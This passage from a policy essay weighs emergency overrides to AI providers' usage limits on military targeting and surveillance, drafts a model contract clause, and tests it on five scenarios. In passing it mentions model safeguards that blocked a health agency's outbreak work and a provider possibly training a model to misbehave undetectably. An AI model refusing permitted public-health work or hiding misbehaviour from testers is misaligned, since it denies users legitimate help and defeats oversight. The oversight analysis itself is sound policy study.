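A reviewer can also judge only what officials submit. In 2022 and 2023, while Britain's housing ministry was investigating unsafe cladding, its contractors used undercover sources. The ministry had no procedure for authorising this, so there was no application to refuse and the case could not appear in the refusal rate. IPCO learned of it because the ministry reported itself, about three months after staff first raised concerns internally.

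Officials may also withhold documents. In July 2024 the British foreign secretary refused to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, papers that some applications had cited. Leveson had never received such a refusal. He got the papers in September, after a change of minister and after formally requesting them under his power to compel disclosure. An outside reviewer of military AI would need a similar power, since a commander has a reason to leave out unfavourable evidence.

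### Patents in a national emergency

Of these laws, TRIPS covers the situation closest to a dispute with an AI provider, because the government acts without a private company's agreement. Article 31 allows a government to authorise the use of a patent without the owner's consent, for example to produce a cheaper medicine. Normally, the proposed user must first try to negotiate a licence on reasonable commercial terms. Under Article 31(b), the government can waive this requirement in "a national emergency or other circumstances of extreme urgency".

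The government must notify the owner as soon as reasonably practicable, and the owner must receive adequate payment. A court or another independent authority must be able to review the authorisation and the amount paid. The owner can challenge the decision, but the government does not need the owner's approval, even afterward.

In the Doha Declaration of 2001, WTO members affirmed that each country may decide what counts as an emergency. Zimbabwe declared a six-month emergency over HIV/AIDS in May 2002 and later extended it to the end of 2008. The epidemic was plainly an emergency, but six years is long enough to negotiate a licence. A contract should therefore let a customer skip the provider's approval only while the emergency continues and there is still no time to get approval.

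Payment works for patents because the owner's loss is mainly financial. Paying Anthropic would not address its objections to lethal autonomous warfare, which concerned reliability and values, or help anyone whom Claude had wrongly selected as a target.

A government with permission to use a patent still needs a way to make the product. A drug manufacturer can often work from the published patent, but a government that overrides the usage limits on a model like OpenAI's needs the provider to run it.

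### Whether a reviewer can undo the use

Surveillance laws can allow officials to act first partly because a later refusal takes away much of what they gained. Suppose an official gains G from a wrongful use, a reviewer refuses it with probability q, and the penalty is F. If the official keeps the gain whatever the reviewer decides, the expected benefit is

G − qF

If a refusal also removes the gain, the expected benefit falls to

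(1 − q)G − qF

Suppose G is 10 and q is 0.9. For the official to expect a loss from wrongful use, the penalty must exceed 11.1 if the official keeps the gain, but only 1.1 if deletion removes it. Deletion therefore lets a law deter abuse with mild penalties, which are less likely to discourage officials from justified uses.

Deletion works only if the reviewer catches most wrongful uses. If the reviewer caught one in ten (q = 0.1), deletion would reduce the penalty needed only from 100 to 90. The duty to submit every emergency use for review is therefore as important as the duty to delete.

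Deletion is also never complete. An investigator who has heard a suspect name an accomplice cannot forget the name, and an agency cannot delete copies it has lost. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to check their laptops, memory sticks and other portable devices. Both failed to find a considerable number that might have held classified material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. Microsoft had a related problem when it cut off Unit 8200's storage, because the unit had apparently already moved the recordings elsewhere.

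When officials use an AI model, there is more material to find and delete if approval is refused. The model may turn a day of intercepted calls into summaries, lists of contacts and scores for how suspicious each person seems, and other software may then use those scores. A duty to delete only the recordings would let officials keep much of what they gained. The AI Act's rule is better because it also covers results and outputs.

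If a reviewer decides that an autonomous strike on a missile launcher and its crew was unjustified, there is nothing comparable to delete, and the commander keeps whatever military advantage the strike brought. A court martial could punish the commander, but the penalty would be the only deterrent, and one severe enough to deter unjustified strikes could also make commanders hesitate to defend a base.

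A reviewer can undo some steps in an operation, but others are permanent. If Claude draws up a list of targets in an emergency, an officer can discard it at any time before someone fires. In a cyberattack, engineers who wrongly disconnect part of a power company's network can usually reconnect it, although a hospital may lose electricity in the meantime. If defenders destroy files on a computer that the attacker has hijacked, its innocent owner may never recover them.

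An exception modelled on FISA would therefore suit Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance better than its limit on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could start an urgent analysis, apply to an independent reviewer within a day, and delete the data and everything Claude derived from it if the reviewer refused. Each application would have to name the people or accounts under analysis, because a request to watch everyone in a city would bring back the mass surveillance the limit forbids. OpenAI's contract could include the same exception.

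## Comparing the cases and drafting a limit

The cases differ most in how much time people had, who decided, and whether anyone could later check the use or repair a mistake.

| Case | Design | Response window | Who decides | Can a reviewer see the use? | Can anyone undo a wrong use? | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile call, as Michael describes it | Live sign-off | 90 seconds | Anthropic | No | No | Too slow for the window |
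| Vetted cybersecurity access | Standing carveout | Hours | Provider, at enrolment | Usually | Sometimes | Defenders who have not enrolled must wait |
| Starshield speed cap | Live sign-off with a technical switch | Minutes to hours | Disputed | The inspector general declined to look | No | The cap stayed for ten days |
| US approval of Ukrainian strikes | Live sign-off | Minutes for moving targets | US defence secretary | Yes | No | It blocked strikes for months |
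| Swiss ammunition | Live sign-off | Months | Swiss government | Yes | No | The law allowed no exception |
| Syria earthquake licence | Standing carveout | Days | Donors and banks | Only through their records | Rarely | Guidance came after 15 days |
| Emergency arms sales | Override with written reasons | Often months | Secretary of State | Yes | Until delivery | Officials used it when they could have waited |
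| Ambulance crews | Standing carveout, with calls for some cases | Minutes | The crew | Through the crew's notes | Often not | Poor records |
| Experimental drugs | Live sign-off, with paperwork later | Hours | The FDA and the manufacturer | Yes | No | The manufacturer can still refuse |
| Texas abortion exception | Standing carveout | Hours to days | The doctor, but often hospital lawyers | Yes | No | Fear delayed lawful treatment |
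| Hospital records | Break-glass procedure | Minutes | The clinician | Yes, if there are few enough to check | Not the loss of privacy | Too many overrides and few checks |
| Shootdown order, 11 September | Live sign-off | Minutes | The President | Afterwards | No | The order came after the last crash |
| Military self-defence | Standing carveout | Seconds to minutes | The commander | Afterwards | No | Crews shot down an airliner and friendly jets |
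| Urgent wiretaps | After-the-fact review | Hours | Attorney General or minister | Only what officials submit | Partly, by deletion | Reviewers may not get all the papers |

Live approval usually failed because there was too little time. On 11 September Cheney decided almost at once, but the order still reached the air defence sector too late. The delay may have prevented a mistaken attack on a medical helicopter over Washington. The FDA's telephone approvals work better because most of the patients can wait hours for treatment.

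Standing exceptions often failed because people were afraid to use them, as in the Texas hospitals and the banks that handle aid payments. Los Angeles paramedics were not afraid to use theirs. Their protocols covered specific medical complaints, they treated such patients every day, and they did not risk life in prison as the Texas doctors did.

Overrides tend to become routine when using them has no consequences for the user. British urgent wiretaps are a partial exception, because a Judicial Commissioner examines every one within days. They remain a small but growing share of warrants.

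Laws that let officials act before getting approval mostly cover actions that someone can partly undo, such as a wiretap. The main exception is self-defence, where a commander may order a shootdown without asking because a missile strike on a base would be irreversible too.

### When it pays to decide in advance

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule gives a law its content before people act, while a standard leaves much of the content to whoever judges them afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the work each requires. The drafter of a rule works out once what the law should require, whereas under a standard everyone who wants to comply has to predict the answer, and a court has to work it out again in each dispute. Rules therefore take less work overall when the same situation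 comes up often. People are also more likely to follow requirements they can look up than ones a judge will settle after they have acted.

Suppose negotiating an exception for malware analysis takes 200 hours, and judging each use without an exception takes five. After 40 uses, the exception has saved as many hours as it took to negotiate. A busy security team might reach 40 uses within a year.

A rare emergency also deserves a rule if people can foresee it and will have no time to think when it happens. A hypersonic missile attack may never come, but it still warrants an exception because an officer with 90 seconds cannot get five hours of legal advice.

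Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate choice, so a rule can be simple or complicated. Extra conditions may sort good uses from bad ones more accurately, but they take longer to check.

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes people respond sensibly to legal wording. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, revisited the choice without assuming that people always behave as rational-choice theory predicts. The Texas case supports his caution, since many Houston hospitals did not relax their policies when the exception became clearer. An AI contract would therefore need clear wording, training, and a penalty that does not deter justified uses.

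### Breaking a rule openly

No drafter can write a rule for an emergency nobody has thought of. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argues that officials may sometimes have to act outside the law in a grave crisis, and that they should then admit it openly and let the public decide whether to ratify what they did. The rule stays the same, so nobody has to stretch it to fit the crisis. Officials must act before they know whether the public will forgive them, and Gross relies on this uncertainty to discourage them from breaking rules lightly.

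Under this approach, the Pentagon would use Claude in breach of the contract, tell Anthropic and Congress, and accept the consequences. Nobody would have to pretend that "missile defense and similar uses" covered a completely different kind of emergency. The approach would work only if the limit were purely contractual.

The main objection is that ratification may be a weak check. A frightened public may approve almost anything, and officials who expect approval have little reason to hold back. On a classified network, the public may never learn of the breach. The uncertainty also deters a scrupulous officer more than a reckless one.

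A contract can keep the useful parts of Gross's proposal, the open admission and the later verdict. It can replace the public with a reviewer who has a security clearance, and state in advance how that reviewer will judge officials.

### Comparing expected losses

A simple calculation shows when a standing carveout is better than live sign-off. Consider a contract period with one real emergency, and let

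- a be the chance that the emergency falls outside the carveout,
- s be the chance that nobody with authority answers in time,
- m be the chance of a misuse under the carveout,
- n be the chance of a misuse under live sign-off,
- B be the harm from blocking a justified use, and
- U be the harm from a misuse.

The expected losses are

L(carveout) = a × B + m × U

L(sign-off) = s × B + n × U

The second formula assumes that an approver who answers in time will approve a justified use. If the approver might wrongly refuse, s should include that chance too.

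In an invented example of a missile attack, the carveout misses 10 percent of emergencies and live sign-off comes too late in 90 percent. The chance of misuse is 5 percent under the carveout and 1 percent under live sign-off, and each kind of error counts as a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is then 10 + 5 = 15 units for the carveout and 90 + 1 = 91 units for live sign-off.

Changing one input at a time shows what it would take to reverse this result.

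| Input | Starting value | Live sign-off becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| a, emergency outside the carveout | 10% | Above 86% |
| s, no answer in time | 90% | Below 14% |
| m, misuse under the carveout | 5% | Above 81% |
| n, misuse under live sign-off | 1% | Never |
| B, harm from blocking a justified use | 100 | Below 5 |
| U, harm from a misuse | 100 | Above 2,000 |

The chance of getting no answer in time is the input most likely to reverse the result in practice, because it depends heavily on the response window. In an outbreak that lasts for weeks, that chance might be 5 percent. Live sign-off would then have an expected loss of 6, compared with 15 for the carveout.

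The harm from misuse can also be large enough to matter, as with surveillance of a whole population, but a ban with no exceptions then becomes an attractive third option. If everyone obeys the ban, it always blocks use in the one real emergency and allows no misuse, so its loss is 100. If there is a 90 percent chance that the provider doesn't answer in time, the carveout is best while the loss from a misuse is below 1,800 and the ban is best above that, so live sign-off is never the best of the three.

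A customer-controlled override can reduce the losses from a carveout that is too narrow. Suppose it covers eight in ten of the emergencies that the carveout misses. Then *a* falls from 10 to 2 percent, and losses fall by 8 units. With these numbers, the override is worth having unless it raises the chance of misuse by more than eight percentage points.

### A model clause

The clause below combines a carveout with an override and later review. It uses live approval only for emergencies that leave at least a day to decide, and a reviewer makes the decision instead of the provider. Its time periods are starting points for negotiation.

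1. Limits. The Customer will not use the Model to (a) fire weapons without a human decision on each target or group of targets, (b) analyse private data about people in the United States without a court order, (c) write or run software that attacks computers, or (d) obtain restricted information about dangerous pathogens.
2. Standing exceptions. Without asking anyone, the Customer may (a) intercept objects with nobody aboard that are attacking people or property it defends, if a person supervises the weapon and can stop it, and tracking data show no crewed aircraft in the line of fire; (b) analyse malicious software found on systems it owns or may lawfully defend; and (c) investigate a suspected outbreak, if it is a public health agency. Users may rely on a superior's statement that these conditions hold unless they know otherwise.
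3. Override. [Named official], or the deputy on duty, may authorise another use that section 1 forbids, for up to 24 hours, if delay would probably cause death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service, and if people could largely repair the harm from a mistake. If the official has 24 hours or more to act, the official must ask the Reviewer first, but may decide alone if no answer comes within 12 hours.
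4. Notice. The official must record the emergency, the time available and the reasons for the use. The official must send this record to the Reviewer within 24 hours and tell the Provider within 72 hours that an override took place. The Provider cannot approve or refuse an override.
5. Logs. The system must automatically preserve every prompt and output for three years, with the model version and the name of the responsible person, in a form that users cannot alter.
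6. Review. The parties will jointly appoint a Reviewer who is outside the official's chain of command and has clearance to see the logs and any related documents. The Reviewer must judge every override within seven days and check a random sample of all other uses each quarter. An override is unjustified only if no reasonable official would have authorised it on the facts known at the time.
7. Consequences. After an unjustified override, the Customer must stop the use, delete the outputs and everything derived from them, and suspend the official's override power for a year. After two such findings within a year, the Provider may end the contract with 90 days' notice. It may not cut off service sooner.
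8. Absolute limits. No emergency permits the Customer to use the Model to (a) launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, (b) attack people without a human decision on each attack, (c) search private data about people selected only by place or group, or (d) make biological or chemical weapons. Sections 2 and 3 do not apply to these uses.
9. Safeguards. The Provider must supply the Model with safeguards that allow every use under section 2 and that the official can lift for a use under section 3. Both parties must test this before deployment and before each new version enters service. The old version stays in service until the new one passes.
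10. Expiry. Each exception in section 2 ends after 12 months unless both parties renew it, but an exception in use at that moment lasts until the emergency ends. Within 60 days of a justified override, the parties must add the use to section 2 or record that they refuse it. Nobody may override again for the same need after a refusal.

Section 6 uses the Texas Supreme Court's test, but an official can read it before the emergency, whereas Texas doctors had to wait almost two years for the court to explain it. The Reviewer must also examine each override, a duty the Pentagon's inspector general did not have after the Starshield disruption.

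The Reviewer also has to sample ordinary uses, to find people who break a limit without declaring an override. Sampling is good at detecting systematic misuse but will probably miss a single incident. If a customer sends a million prompts in a quarter and the Reviewer reads 1,000 of them, one forbidden prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of being in the sample. If 5,000 of the prompts belong to a secret surveillance programme, the sample has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

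Section 9 is probably the hardest to carry out. Because nobody can remove a trained refusal during an attack, the provider would have to install a second, more permissive model in advance and restrict access to it. The system should alert the Reviewer whenever someone opens that model.

### Testing the clause on five emergencies

**When a missile leaves 90 seconds to act**, section 2(a) applies, and nobody has to call Anthropic or even a senior officer. The unit can assign a supervisor and connect the tracking data well before an attack. During the attack, the supervisor has to confirm that the object is attacking and has nobody aboard, and that the line of fire is clear. If the tracking data fail, the supervisor can still choose the target personally and fire, because section 1(a) forbids only firing without a human decision.

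The clause does not guarantee a correct identification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have believed the conditions were met, and its battery lacked the link that the tracking requirement depends on.

If the commander also wants to destroy the launcher, section 8(b) applies to the strike because the launcher has a crew. Claude may help find the launcher, but a person must decide whether to attack it.

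The same exception applies to a drone swarm, and the supervisor does not have to approve each shot. This would have met Michael's objection to bargaining over one scenario at a time. His accounts of that bargaining differ. Pirate Wires, an online publication, quotes him as saying that Anthropic granted an exception for a drone swarm and then, when he raised missiles, told him to "just call me every time something happens". SecurityWeek, a cybersecurity news site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic granted one for a hypersonic missile and that he then asked about drones. An exception for attacking objects with nobody aboard covers both drones and missiles, whichever he raised first.

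A swarm is a harder case than a single missile because the attack may last for hours and friendly helicopters may need to fly through it. The base could divide the sky into sectors and allow automatic fire only in those without crewed aircraft. In the other sectors, a person would have to approve each target or group of targets.

**Ransomware in a hospital.** Section 2(b) lets technicians take apart the malware at two in the morning, and under section 9 the model should already have passed a test on this task. The technicians do not need the named official's approval unless they want to do something else that section 1(c) forbids, such as running an attack program against their own locked server to recover patient files. The deputy on duty could authorise that if the hospital has backups or a copy of the disk, because the technicians could then repair a mistake.

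Attacking the criminals' server would fail the condition about repair, because the server may belong to an innocent company. The attack may also be illegal, and a contract with an AI provider cannot change that.

The clause doesn't help a small hospital that never negotiated one, and few hospitals could afford their own Reviewer. To solve much of this, a provider could put section 2(b) into its standard terms and let hospitals enrol in advance, and a regional health authority could share one Reviewer among them.

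**An outbreak investigation.** Section 2(c) gives a public health agency permission, but the CDC's problem in 2025 was the model's safeguards. The test that section 9 requires would have revealed this problem before the agency needed the answers, if it used the questions epidemiologists actually ask.

Some requests would still be hard to classify. An agency might ask which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine, so that it can watch for them, but the answer could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. If the agency and the provider disagree about whether this counts as investigating an outbreak, they usually have days to ask the Reviewer under section 3. The official could not use an override if the answer was dangerous, because nobody can repair the harm once such information gets out.

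**Bulk surveillance after a terrorist attack.** Suppose police believe ten accomplices are hiding in a city of a million people, and officials want the model to search everyone's messages and location records. Section 8(c) forbids this, however urgent the threat. If the model wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 false leads for at most ten real ones. The search might still find an accomplice the police would otherwise miss, so the ban could lead to deaths in a particular case. The ban reflects a judgment that the power to search everyone is too dangerous to grant through a declaration of emergency.

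Officials could still use section 3 to search the records of a known attacker and of people whom specific evidence connects to the attack. The Reviewer would judge the search within seven days, and if it was unjustified, the agency would have to delete the results. Section 1(b) goes further than Anthropic's limit, which covers only mass surveillance, because targeted searches can grow quickly. If the attacker had 100 contacts and each of them had 100 others, two steps would reach about 10,000 people. The Reviewer would have to ensure that a link to the attacker's phone does not by itself count as specific evidence against them.

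### Whether a provider should have any say

Critics of usage limits argue that an elected government should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit's majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

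The clause addresses most of the second concern. Under it, the provider has no role in an operation, cannot refuse an override, and cannot cut off service without 90 days' notice. The Pentagon tests each version of the model before relying on it and can keep the old one if the new one refuses something it should allow. A provider could still train a model to misbehave in ways the tests miss, but an "all lawful uses" contract carries the same risk.

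The first concern is stronger, because the clause forbids some uses that the law may permit. But the provider is setting terms for a sale, and the government can decline them before it depends on the product. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years before the dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. During that time the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. Germany accepted a similar restriction when it bought Swiss ammunition, and the restriction did not put Switzerland in command of the German army.

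This answer depends on the Pentagon having another supplier, which it does, because OpenAI and Google have accepted terms that allow lawful uses. If every company with a capable model insisted on the same limit, a handful of executives would in effect be making defence policy, and Congress would have a good reason to decide the matter itself. The same would be true if every company dropped the limit, because the people under surveillance aren't parties to any of these contracts.

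The objection does rule out live approval by the provider in a military emergency, because Anthropic has no public mandate to decide how to respond to an incoming missile.

### Whether exceptions will swallow the limit

Civil libertarians are likely to object that each exception makes the next one easier. In a Boston Review essay, Gross describes an "assumption of separation", the belief that a society can keep its counterterrorism measures apart from its ordinary law. He argues that this belief makes people more willing to tolerate extraordinary measures. Many cases in the history of emergency powers support the objection, including Zimbabwe's long patent emergency and the American arms-sale waivers.

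Section 10 is meant to make this kind of growth visible. An override lasts a day, and the parties must then either write the use into the contract or refuse it. Before each annual renewal, the Reviewer should tell both sides how often the customer used each exception and how many of the sampled uses fell outside its wording. An exception that the customer used 3,000 times in a year is part of ordinary business, and the parties should decide whether they would have agreed to it on that basis.

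The random sample in section 6 should also catch a change of labels like the one at Oslo University Hospital, because the Reviewer reads the prompts and not just the category the user chose.

None of this would stop a provider that badly needs the contract from agreeing to a wider exception each year. The two sides could even agree to delete section 8. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days. They made the terms stricter, but they could have loosened them just as fast. A few absolute limits therefore belong in legislation, as the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed for decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Congress could repeal such a law, but only after a public vote.
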